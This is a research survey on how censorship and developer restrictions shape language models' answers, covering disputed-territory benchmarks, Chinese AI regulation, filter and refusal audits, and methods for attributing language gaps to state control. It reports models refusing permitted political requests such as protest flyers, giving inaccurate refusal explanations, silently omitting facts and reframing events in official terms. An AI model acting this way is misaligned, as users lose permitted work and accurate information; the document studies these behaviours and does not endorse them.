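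More recent reports also concern search. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes a test in which the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, put 300 queries about the war to four chatbots in five languages, none of them Russian or Ukrainian. The language of the query had only a limited effect on how often the chatbots cited Russian state sources. In July 2026, Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that mainstream chatbots were still citing a Russian outlet under European Union sanctions.

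### Disputed territories

Researchers can use territorial disputes to compare many countries on the same kind of question. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2024), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, built the BorderLines dataset from a Wikipedia list of disputes, with 720 questions about 251 territories in 49 languages. For each territory, a tester asks, in the languages of the countries that claim it, which country it belongs to. For example, Morocco claims Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast, so the tester asks about it in Spanish and Arabic.

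If a model names Spain as the owner of a disputed territory when asked in Spanish, and Morocco when asked in Arabic, its answers are inconsistent, and each favours the claimant whose language the question used. The reverse pattern would be just as inconsistent, but national text in each language would be unlikely to cause it.

Later work has used the dataset to test whether better use of search results makes models more consistent. *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025) uses two measures:

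agreement in English = territories for which the English answer names the controlling country / all territories tested,

agreement across languages = territories for which the answers in English and both claimants' languages all name it / all territories tested.

A model that names the controlling country for 80 of 100 territories in English, and for 50 in all three languages, has an agreement of 80% in English and 50% across languages. The second measure combines accuracy with consistency, so a model that named the same wrong country in all three languages would score zero. It also requires a known controller, which BorderLines gives for only 161 of its territories. For the other 90, a tester can check only whether the answers match.

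A model's answers to these questions can differ between languages even without censorship. Japan and South Korea both claim the Liancourt Rocks, and writers in each country can sincerely support their own side without state direction. Such disputes could provide a baseline. If a model's answers about the rocks differed as much between Japanese and Korean as its answers about Crimea did between Russian and Ukrainian, the difference on Crimea would be weak evidence of state control.

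*Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) adds up to ten of the most relevant Wikipedia passages to each BorderLines question in each search setting. For Ceuta, one setting draws on the English, Arabic and Spanish editions. Labels record whether each passage is relevant and which claimant's view it supports. A tester can give a model the same passages whatever the language of the question, or keep the question fixed and change only the passages. This separates the effect of the sources from the effect of the query language, which audits of live chatbots cannot do when the search returns different pages each time.

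In the 2025 paper's method, a model sets out and compares the arguments in such passages before it answers. For GPT-4o, this raised the two agreement measures by 15% and 19.6% compared with ordinary use of the retrieved passages. The method did not change the model's weights, so any slant from its training text remained when it answered without retrieved passages.

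## Restrictions added by the developer

In March 2025 researchers asked Alibaba's chatbot Qwen who the leader of China is. Qwen correctly named Xi Jinping, and Alibaba's server sent the answer to the researchers' computer, but the web page ended up showing a connection error and a warning about inappropriate content. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, recovered the answer by decrypting the traffic between the server and the browser. An ordinary user sees such an answer for a moment at most, and so cannot easily tell whether the model could answer correctly.

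The effects of a developer's own restrictions can resemble each effect of censored training text. If a company removes articles about a protest from its training set, its model will learn as little about the protest as if censors had deleted those articles from the web. A model post-trained on officially approved answers may use the same phrases as one trained on a lot of state news. A filter can hide facts that the model learned. These effects don't count as part of the imprint, even when a government demands the restrictions.

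### What China requires of AI companies

China has no comprehensive AI law, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. Its first rules specifically for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4, as translated in Sidley's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), requires providers to "adhere to the core socialist values" and bans content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. Pan and Xu (2026) write in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that the ban also covers content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability.

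Companies must also make sure their training data is lawful, screen out illegal content and retrain models that produce it. Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before release. The measures exempt services that are not open to the public in China, but foreign users can still face the restrictions if a company uses the same model at home and abroad.

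Technical standards set numerical requirements for these duties. According to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, a company must submit 2,000 test questions and keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords. The model must respond acceptably to at least 90% of the questions. On a sensitive question, both a refusal and an answer within official limits count as acceptable. The model may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions. This limit gives companies some reason to prefer approved answers to refusals, although CEIAS thinks the companies most likely write the harmless questions themselves.

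The CAC audits models' answers to politically sensitive questions. During a campaign from April to July 2025, it reported that BaiChuan had stopped using "questionable data sources" and adopted strict standards for collecting web pages, and that other companies had improved their blocking of sensitive content. A BaiChuan model could therefore lack knowledge of a topic because censors deleted pages about it or because the company chose not to collect them.

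By November 2025, 611 AI services and 306 apps had registered. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) counts another 48 services and 46 apps or functions in January and February 2026. New rules followed on 10 April for services that imitate a human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction (Jiang, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*, 2026). The rules took effect on 15 July. They have their own content requirements and safety assessments but do not cover services such as automated customer support, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

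### Filters around the model

Ablove and colleagues studied five Chinese chat services in March 2025. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they prepared 80 potentially sensitive questions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, and asked each service every question five times. A service could block a question on arrival, during or after a web search, or while the model was answering. The table shows how many of the 80 questions each service blocked at least once.

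| Service | English | Simplified | Traditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The results vary much more between services than between languages. If a lack of mainland text had caused the missing answers, Simplified Chinese should have had the most of them, but only Qwen blocked more questions in Simplified than in Traditional. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked exactly the same questions on arrival in both scripts, which is consistent with a filter that treats the scripts alike.

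When a service blocked a question on arrival, it usually did so every time the researchers repeated the question. Services were much less consistent about blocking during the answer. In 349 cases, a service cut off its answer to a question in a particular language at least once, but it did so all five times in only 29 of them. A tester who asks once may therefore record a full answer that the service would usually hide.

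### Nine models and 145 questions

Pan and Xu sent their questions through the developers' programming interfaces, which avoided most of the software that chat services add around the models. They prepared 145 questions in June 2023, drawing on Human Rights Watch reports and earlier records of censored events and blocked Wikipedia pages. In each question, they asked the model to "please tell me about" a subject such as Liu Xiaobo, the Great Firewall or the Charity Law.

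Four of the nine models came from China: BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek. The other five were Llama 2, an "uncensored" version of Llama 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The researchers tested DeepSeek and GPT-4o in 2025 and the rest in 2023. All nine now have successors. The researchers held 100 separate conversations with each model at each setting, though they could not complete that many with Ernie Bot. Every conversation contained all 145 questions in random order, so that no question always followed the same one. They tested the models in Simplified Chinese and English, except for Ernie Bot, which they tested only in Chinese.

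A reply counted as a refusal if it was no longer than 100 characters and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The other five models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. BaiChuan refused most often on democracy movements, followed by ethnic issues and protests, and rarely on historical events or on China's leaders and policies. The other Chinese-built models showed a similar pattern. DeepSeek also refused an ordinary request for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

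The researchers also counted completely inaccurate answers, meaning those that lacked the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. Pan and Xu describe three kinds of inaccurate answer:

- **Refutation** disputes the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, a Chinese-built model replied that no official information in China identified him as one.
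- **Avoidance** leaves out the main point. An answer about internet censorship said that the government manages the internet according to law, and did not mention the Great Firewall.
- **Fabrication** supplies something false. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

About 22% of DeepSeek's replies were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. The researchers excluded Llama 2 because it sometimes answered Chinese questions in English. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were at about 8%, not significantly different from GPT-3.5 according to Pan and Xu's supplement. BaiChuan's figure may understate how inaccurate its answers were, because it answered so few questions. If the 8% is a share of all its replies, about one in five of its actual answers were completely inaccurate.

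Inaccurate answers are harder than refusals to attribute to a company's rules. Pan and Xu note that a model may invent an answer because it had little training text on the subject. The strange biography of Liu Xiaobo could therefore be a sign of the imprint, since censors removed his name from the Chinese web. The refusal measure has the same problem to a lesser degree, because it counts "I do not know" as a refusal.

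### Origin against language

To find out whether training text could explain the refusals, Pan and Xu compared each model's language gap, here between Chinese and English, with the origin gap:

origin gap = refusal rate of Chinese-built models − refusal rate of other models, in the same language.

Suppose a Chinese-built model refuses 36% of questions in Chinese and 30% in English, while an American model refuses 1% in both. The Chinese-built model's language gap is 6 percentage points, but the origin gap between the two models is 35 points in Chinese and 29 in English. If the Chinese-built model refused mainly because of what it learned from Chinese text, switching to English should have reduced its refusals much more.

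Pan and Xu found that every model they tested in both languages refused more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese-built models and the rest. They conclude that training text may explain some of the difference between the two groups of models but cannot explain all of it.

The argument is strongest for refusals, which developers usually teach in post-training. It is weaker for the content of answers, because what a model learns from Chinese text can carry over into its English answers, as the experiment with scripted news showed. A model built in China may also have more Chinese text in its training set than an American one, so its origin and training text are not fully separate explanations.

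Other explanations include weaker technology and different customers. Pan and Xu tested these with 30 of the 145 questions, chosen because Chinese authorities allow some public discussion of their subjects or promote an official account of them. The subjects include Xi Jinping, the 1911 Revolution and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The Chinese-built models refused these questions much less often than the other questions, and the difference from the other models shrank. A model that refused because of poor engineering should have refused both sets about as often.

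This is good evidence against a general technical weakness, but weaker evidence against missing text. The researchers checked their choice of the 30 subjects by confirming that information about them was available on Baidu, the censored Chinese search engine. Chinese text survives on subjects that censors tolerate, so a model affected only by deletion would also do better on these questions.

The timing of the rules also suggests that regulation may have increased refusals. Pan and Xu tested a version of ChatGLM released before the 2023 measures took effect, and it refused far less than the Chinese-built models released afterwards. But ChatGLM began as an academic project, which might also explain why it refused less. Pan and Xu warn that their study observed the models at particular moments and does not establish that regulation caused the refusals.

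### Open refusal and silent omission

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a model can withhold information. In "hard censorship", or open refusal, the user gets an apology, an error message or an irrelevant stock reply. In "soft censorship", or silent omission, the model answers but leaves out something important. The paper uses the word "censorship" without assuming that anyone intended the result.

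The data came from the earlier study of how models describe political figures. In that study, 14 models from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel were asked to "tell me about" 2,371 people, in whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported. Of the 156,486 replies, 3.3% were refusals.

The form of a refusal is some evidence of its source. An error message, or an identical reply to many different questions, suggests a filter outside the model. A refusal in varied wording more likely comes from post-training, though some of these replies only said that the model did not know the person asked about.

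The two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often in Russian, and most often about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often about Chinese figures than about others, but the language they refused in most often was Arabic. Claude and GPT-4o refused more often in Chinese than in other languages. A version of Gemini with Google's default safety filters refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. A high refusal rate in one language can therefore have little to do with censorship in the country where people speak it.

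Omissions are harder to count because someone has to decide what an answer should have included. Noels and colleagues used the other models' answers as the standard. They checked whether each description of a person included an accusation of harm, such as war crimes, or credit for some good, such as advancing human rights. If at least 80% of the models included a point, they counted its absence from another model's description as an omission. For example, at least 80% of the models included an accusation of at least one crime for 310 people from one group of developed countries, and GPT-4o left out such an accusation for 9% of them.

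Baidu's model, Wenxiaoyan, seldom refused questions about Chinese figures but had a high rate of omissions, which a study of refusals alone would have missed. The evidence is limited because in English the models agreed on an accusation of crime for only nine of the 57 people born in China. Wenxiaoyan also wrote shorter answers, which have room for fewer facts of any kind.

This method compares models with each other, so it cannot detect when nearly all of them leave out a fact. It is better suited to finding one developer's restrictions than an imprint that all models share.

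*R1dacted* defines "local censorship" by the same kind of comparison: one model refuses a subject or answers inaccurately because of its owner's policies, while a reference group of other models answers normally. If all the models refuse, as they do when someone asks how to build a bomb, the cause is probably a safety rule common to the industry. The choice of reference group matters because Chinese companies answer to the same regulator, so a restriction that looks local beside American models may look normal beside Chinese ones.

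### From refusing to reframing

A model can also replace missing facts with an official version. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in models that read images, using 200 pictures on politically sensitive themes. It tested seven Chinese-built models and two from Western companies, Pixtral and Llama 3.2, in Chinese and English. Some tests asked the models to describe a picture, while others only named the subject. One model described tanks on Beijing's Chang'an Avenue as a "military parade", and another answer called a detention facility a "vocational skills education and training center".

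Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each of 21,708 answers advanced the government's official account. The table gives the share that did and the share of refusals.

| Models and language | Official framing | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-built, in Chinese | 18.7% | 4.1% |
| Chinese-built, in English | 7.1% | 5.2% |
| Others, in Chinese | 6.4% | 1.0% |
| Others, in English | 1.6% | 3.6% |

For official framing, the language gap in the Chinese-built models (11.6 points) was about as large as the origin gap in Chinese (12.3 points), unlike in Pan and Xu's results. One likely reason is that the two studies measured different behaviour. Yang and colleagues found slightly fewer refusals in Chinese than in English, so their language gap comes from the content of the models' answers. The two Western models also used official framing more often in Chinese, although China's rules for AI companies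 did not shape their development. Audits have found similar gaps in American text models.

Alibaba's models changed markedly over four generations, released between August 2024 and November 2025.

| Model | Refusals | Official framing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

A confident description of the wrong event gives users no sign that they should look elsewhere, as a refusal would, and the usual automatic checks tend to miss it. A search for typical refusal phrases caught 73% of the refusals in the study but only 4.6% of the answers with official framing. To someone counting only refusals, Qwen would have seemed to become more open.

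Yang and colleagues think changes in post-training are a likely cause, but the newer models were also slightly larger, and the last one had a different design. Newer models may also recognise more of the people and events in the pictures, and a model can apply official framing only to subjects it recognises. When the researchers named a subject in words instead of showing a picture of it, official framing rose from 9.8% to 36.5%.

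The size of the gap in official framing between the Chinese-built models and the others is uncertain. The Chinese-built models used official framing 3.2 times as often according to Claude's labels, but 1.6 times as often according to those of a second judge, GPT-5.5. Human experts' labels on a sample of 200 answers also gave a ratio of 1.6. With only two Western models for comparison, the gap was not statistically significant at the level of whole models. Both AI judges also missed more than half of the cases that most of the human experts identified, so the true rates of official framing are probably higher.

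### Chinese answers about other countries

CEIAS looked for official Chinese positions in answers that should not have been about China. In April 2026 it asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories, on subjects from food to human rights, first in English and then in Mandarin. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia and then moved on to China's peaceful development "under the leadership of the Communist Party of China".

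Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3. A score of 2 or more meant that material about China had replaced much of the material about the country in question. Excluding answers about Taiwan, 551 of 5,760 answers in English, or about 10%, scored 2 or more. The next table covers only the ten most sensitive topics.

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
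| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

Three of the four models have large language gaps. In an American model, such a gap would suggest that Chinese training text was responsible. In these models, it could equally arise because the developers concentrated their political post-training on Chinese, the language of most of their domestic users. Qwen has no gap on these topics but is still restricted. It gave unsatisfactory answers to 97.5% of the questions about Taiwan, and began its answer to one about the island's national cuisine by asserting that Taiwan belongs to China.

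These figures are uncertain because CEIAS asked each question only once in each language and translated the questions automatically. It also reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosting companies, some of which may add their own instructions. Moonshot and DeepSeek have since released newer models.

### Requests to criticise governments

Developers outside China also restrict political answers, and the restrictions can depend on the country under discussion. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes a test of ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions and is funded by a trust that Meta set up. In March 2026 it sent the models prompts in English from Australia, with the hosting services' additional safety filters switched off.

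The Board chose five countries that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five places that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). It asked each model to write a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about leaders and institutions in each place. The models refused 34% of these requests for the restrictive countries and 14% for the freer ones. AEI's *Chilling Political Dissent* reports a refusal rate of 45% for China. A flyer or poem that praised its target or stayed neutral also counted as a refusal, so the rates include some cases where a model left out the criticism without saying so.

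The gap did not appear in every kind of request. When the Board asked for yes-or-no opinions, such as whether a leader had done a good job, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups. They refused over 90% of requests to justify or satirise violence, again with little difference between the groups.

The models varied widely on the flyers and limericks:

| Model | Refusals, freer countries | Refusals, restrictive countries |
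|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping. In one refusal it said it could not write a flyer about "any other political leader" either, but it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. The Board warns that a model's explanation of why it refused is not reliable.

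The Board could not determine the cause. It suspects that models learn weak associations from their training text, while post-training produces the more consistent patterns. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of the requests about restrictive countries, while its Gemini 3 Flash refused none. A difference in what Thai or Chinese censors deleted is unlikely to explain that gap, which supports the view that the developer's choices play a role.

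Speech laws also do not fully predict the refusals. Gemini 3 Pro wrote every requested flyer criticizing Turkey's president, although Turkey punishes such criticism. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, where speech is free, compared with 7.5% for the other four countries with freer speech. Some models may be refusing because a subject has a reputation for being sensitive.

An effect like this can arise entirely in English. Foreign newspapers report freely that people in Thailand go to prison for insulting the king, and a model can learn from those reports that a flyer against him is dangerous. If its developer has also trained it to avoid putting people at risk, it may refuse to write the flyer for someone in Australia, where the flyer is legal. No government wrote or deleted any of that text, so the refusal is not part of the imprint. The models' answers offer some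 support for this explanation. When models advised against protesting in a restrictive country, their reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of cases, compared with 12% for freer countries.

A rule of this kind depends on the name of the country and can work the same way in every language. Suppose a model refuses 45% of requests to criticise China's government and 10% of requests to criticise Britain's, whether the user writes in Chinese or English. Its language gap is zero for both countries, so an audit that only compares languages would miss the rule. To find the 35-point difference, the tester has to keep the language fixed and change the country.

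## Whether a gap between languages is evidence of censorship

Many audits find that a model is kinder to a government, or leaves out more, in one language than in another. A researcher who attributes such a gap to state control relies on four premises:

1. State control changed the text available in that language.
2. Answers in a language draw mainly on text in that language.
3. The gap follows state control and not culture.
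4. Post-training did not create the gap.

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that the result of each of their six studies has other possible explanations, some of them benign. They argue that state control best explains all six results together.

The definition of the imprint shows what a researcher has to rule out. Let M be the real model and M′ the imaginary one trained on text that the state never altered. For any question and score,

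language gap in M = (imprint in Chinese − imprint in English) + language gap in M′.

Suppose M answers favourably about China's government 70% of the time in Chinese and 40% in English, a gap of 30 points. If M′ would have a gap of 10 points, and state control has also made the English answers 5 points more favourable, the imprint in Chinese is 30 − 10 + 5 = 25 points. Nobody can observe the gap in M′, which includes the effects of culture, translation and post-training.

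The formula also shows why the absence of a gap proves little. Waight and colleagues point out that a company could remove the gap by secretly translating every question. If it translated them all into English, any imprint on the model's English answers would remain.

### Whether state control changed the training text

A government controls what people publish in its own country, but developers collect text from around the world, and about 29% of Chinese speakers live outside mainland China. A referee for the *Nature* paper objected that government propaganda is only a small fraction of Chinese text and is mixed with neutral and even opposing material.

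Waight and colleagues replied that the fraction is large on the subjects that matter, such as leaders and institutions. Developers could still have removed such text before training, but Good Authority cites state phrases that commercial models had memorised, which suggests that some of it remained.

For Chinese, this is strong evidence that state-written text reached the models, but much weaker evidence about deleted text. The researchers did not repeat the search for the languages of the other 37 countries they studied.

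### Whether answers follow the text of their own language

A model can write in Chinese while following patterns it learned from English. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) compared how people and models interpret demonstratives, words such as "this" and "that", from their own perspective and from someone else's. Chinese speakers switched easily between the two perspectives, while English speakers were less consistent. The models answered almost identically in both languages, in a pattern closer to that of the English speakers. In four conditions, the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Pro chose one type of answer differed by at most six percentage points between English and Chinese (64% and 68%, 58% and 62%, 40% and 40%, 38% and 44%).

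A vaccine test that Waight and colleagues ran alongside their comparison of countries also shows how strongly English, or at least American text, can influence models. They tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus on 1,128 official recommendations from 59 countries. When a country's official age for a vaccine differed from the American one, the models gave the American age between 51% and 69% of the time.

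The same test also supports a weaker version of the premise. The more exclusive a language was to one country, the more often the models gave that country's vaccination age. Some answers cited the country's health ministry unprompted. The argument from a language gap requires only that the language of the question gives text in that language more weight, even if answers don't draw mainly on it. The vaccine results are consistent with this.

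A gap between languages can arise without censorship. A health ministry sets its country's vaccine schedule, and other sites repeat what it publishes, so it can influence a model without deleting anyone's text or misleading anyone. A parent who asks the model in two languages when to vaccinate a child may get two different ages, each of them official advice in some country. Such a gap shows that an institution supplied much of the text on a subject, but does not establish whether it also silenced other writers.

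### Whether culture explains the gap

People who write in different languages may hold different values without any pressure from a government. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave GPT a large set of psychological tests in Chinese and English. In Chinese, its answers were more interdependent, meaning they put more weight on a person's ties to a group, and more holistic, meaning they focused more on context than on separate objects. MIT Sloan reports that ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, shifted in the same way. Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, had already found that older models could express different cultural values when asked the same question in the two languages.

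A political gap between languages might be only one example of a general tendency for models to express different values in different languages, but that tendency may not be reliable. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, objected that Lu and colleagues had tested only two models, with between 4 and 12 items in each task. They ran four similar experiments on eight newer models, with 30 to 60 items in each language, and found no overall effect of the prompt's language in any experiment. Individual models from OpenAI and from Chinese companies did shift with the prompt's language on some tasks, but Gemini 2.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 did not shift on any.

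This was not an exact replication, because Lu and colleagues had not released their test items. In one experiment, Sun and Wang also told the models to answer as an average Chinese person in both languages, which could have hidden an effect of language. *Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the original study, declined their reply, saying it did not fundamentally challenge the conclusions. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) found small differences between Chinese and English prompts in the direction seen among people on one task, and a difference in the opposite direction on another.

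Effects this small and unstable are a poor explanation for the large, consistent gap in answers about China's government. But political opinions may differ between languages more than these psychological traits do, so tests on political subjects are better evidence.

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* describes such a test. Buyl and colleagues had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people in whichever of six languages each model supported. In a new conversation, each model read its own description and rated the writer's apparent opinion of the person, from very negative to very positive. The researchers labelled the people with 61 political tags, such as support for the European Union, and averaged the ratings for each tag. They subtracted the overall average for each tag and for each language, so that a language with higher ratings for everyone would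 not stand out.

Answers in Chinese were still relatively favourable to people with pro-China positions, and answers in Russian leaned towards Russia and against the West. A model's origin made a broadly similar difference. American models answering in English gave higher ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese did, while the Chinese models gave higher ratings to Chinese, Russian, Soviet and North Korean leaders. That comparison changes language and origin together, so it cannot show how much each contributes. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes, and their results fit both state control and sincere differences of opinion.

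The comparison of 37 countries is the best available answer to the cultural objection. If national pride caused the gap, models should also describe Norway's government more favorably in Norwegian than in English. Waight and colleagues found little difference, or the reverse, in the countries with the freest press. The cultural explanation therefore requires that people sincerely think better of their governments where the press is less free. That is possible, but it is a more specific claim than saying that culture causes the gap. National pride also doesn't explain why several models described North Korea more favorably in Chinese than in English.

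### Whether English is a fair baseline

English is not a neutral starting point, because a free press publishes a lot of criticism. Buyl and colleagues go further and argue that neutrality is a cultural and political idea, so they describe how models differ without calling any of them biased.

The definition of the imprint avoids this problem because it compares a model with M′, the model it would have been without censorship, rather than with a neutral one. But the imprint is hard to estimate from English answers, because English text about China comes largely from foreigners, whereas M′ would have learned from Chinese writers who were free to publish. Suppose again that a model's answers are favourable 70% of the time in Chinese and 40% in English, a gap of 30 points. If free Chinese writers would have brought the Chinese figure to 55%, the imprint is 15 points. If they would have been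 harsher than foreigners and brought it to 30%, the imprint is 40 points.

The results for the freest countries, such as Norway and Denmark, suggest that the harsher case is at least plausible. If a free Chinese press had the same effect as the press in those countries, the gap between Chinese and English would not exaggerate the imprint of censorship. But those countries are weak evidence about China because they differ from it in much more than press freedom.

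### When subtracting a control misleads

Testers often estimate the gap in M′ from subjects that no government has reason to censor. Suppose a tester uses China's railways as the control and gets these shares of favourable answers:

| Subject | Chinese | English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's government | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| China's railways | 55% | 45% | 10 points |

The excess gap is 30 − 10 = 20 points. This equals the difference between the imprints in Chinese and English if state control did not affect the answers about railways and every other difference between the languages affects both subjects equally.

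The first condition fails if state media have published thousands of articles praising high-speed trains. If these articles account for 8 of the 10 points on railways, only 2 points come from other causes, and the tester should have reported 28 points instead of 20.

If the other condition fails, the excess gap can be large without any censorship. Suppose that neither Japan nor South Korea has altered any text about the Liancourt Rocks, which both claim, and that a model assigns the rocks to South Korea in 80% of its Korean answers and 35% of its Japanese ones. On undisputed islands, its answers in the two languages differ by only 5 points. Sincere disagreement then produces the whole excess gap of 45 − 5 = 40 points, which is twice the figure for China's government in the example above.

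A good control subject must arouse as much national feeling as the sensitive one but be free of state influence. Such subjects are hard to find within one country, because governments tend to control the text on whatever people feel strongly about. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing countries with different degrees of press freedom and asking about the same kind of subject for each, the country's own government.

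### Whether post-training created the gap

A developer can create a gap between languages by accident. Suppose a pretrained model answers favourably about a government 60% of the time in both Chinese and English. Its developer then post-trains it, mostly in English, to give more balanced answers. If the rate falls to 40% in English but only to 50% in Chinese, the result is a 10-point gap that state control did not cause.

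In their reply to the referee, Waight and colleagues argued that post-training should narrow the gap, because it changes weights that all languages share and because research on reducing toxic output has found that the effects of such training carry over from one language to another. They also suspected that the values developers train into their models are generally unsympathetic to authoritarian governments. But the invented example shows that this argument holds only if the effects carry over almost completely, since post-training can open a gap when they carry over only in part.

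Comparing countries again gives a better answer. Developers probably do less post-training in Turkmen than in Danish, which could leave a model's answers in Turkmen less critical. But less post-training should also make answers in Turkmen about the United States less critical, and the researchers' small check generally found no such pattern.

Some developers release an open model both before and after post-training, which allows a more direct test. Comparisons of such pairs have found that post-training can create a preference for one country over another, and that the size of the change can depend on the prompt's language. A tester who finds a gap in an open model should therefore check whether it existed before post-training. Pretrained models do not answer questions reliably, so the tester could compare the probabilities they assign to matched favourable and critical statements.

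Nobody outside the companies that build them can run this test on most commercial models. For Chinese-built models, the premise is weakest on refusals, which vary far more with a model's origin than with the language of the question.

### Whether the measurements can be trusted

An LLM judge is trained on much of the same web text as the models it assesses. If official praise is common in that text, the judge may miss it and understate the gap. The judge may also overstate the gap by counting every official phrase as approval, even when an answer quotes it to criticise it.

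Waight and colleagues checked their judges in several ways. In the comparison of 37 countries, they got very similar results for the Claude models when they used GPT-4o as the judge instead of Claude 3 Opus. Results for the GPT models were also very similar when they averaged the probabilities the judge assigned to each choice instead of counting its choices. When the judge read the Claude models' answers in the national language instead of English, the differences between free and unfree countries shrank somewhat but did not disappear.

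These checks cannot rule out a slant that both judges share, and only people can provide an independent standard. Human labels supported the judges' results on Chinese and English prompts, but the researchers report no human check for languages like Turkmen or Tajik. Human judgement has limits too. The nine assistants in the blind test had taken substantial courses on Chinese politics, grown up in China, or both, but the researchers gave them no written rules for judging which answer was "more positive". They told the assistants to guess when unsure and varied the order of the answers so that guesses would average about 50%.

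The ratings in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* are harder to compare between languages, because each model rated its own descriptions. If a model has learned mostly from Chinese text that praises a leader, it may rate a flattering description of him in Chinese as neutral. Having one judge compare two answers in the same language avoids this problem but requires translation.

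In the comparison of 37 countries, GPT-4o translated all the questions and answers. When it was also the model being tested, it therefore wrote the answers, translated them and chose the more favourable one. The researchers tested its translations by having it translate 108 questions into each language and back, then measuring how close in meaning the results were to the originals. This check covered only questions, and although it can detect a garbled one, it could miss a change in tone. If a translation turned "regime" into "government", the two versions would still score as very similar, but the milder word might draw a more favourable answer.

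Translating the answers into English is meant to hide which prompt produced them, but a judge may still recognise an answer that began in Chinese from a phrase such as "people's democracy". Testers could reduce these problems by using several independent translations of each question, some by people, and checking whether the gap appears with all of them.

### Deletion or added text

Even a gap caused by state control would not show whether the government had deleted text or added it. Good Authority mentions deletion first, explaining that when a country bans its media from criticising the government, the training text may contain less criticism. But the studies of China behind that explanation searched for added text, tested whether models had memorised it, and trained a model on more of it. None of them measured the effect of missing criticism.

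The comparison of countries cannot separate the effects of deletion and added text either. Among the narrower measures that Waight and colleagues tried, website blocking is closer to deletion, and the delivery of a single doctrine is closer to added text. Both gave nearly the same pattern as the general press freedom index, as expected if governments that do one usually do the other. The comparison of Baidu Baike with Chinese Wikipedia also combines the two effects.

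An experiment could separate them by training small models from scratch on invented events. For each event, such as a fatal factory fire followed by a protest, the researchers would write 1,000 documents, with the names of the dead in only 500 of the critical ones. They would then prepare four versions of the collection:

| Version | Critical | Favourable | Share critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 600 | 400 | 60% |
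| Deletion: remove the 500 documents with names | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| Addition: add 2,000 scripted articles | 600 | 2,400 | 20% |
| Both | 100 | 2,400 | 4% |

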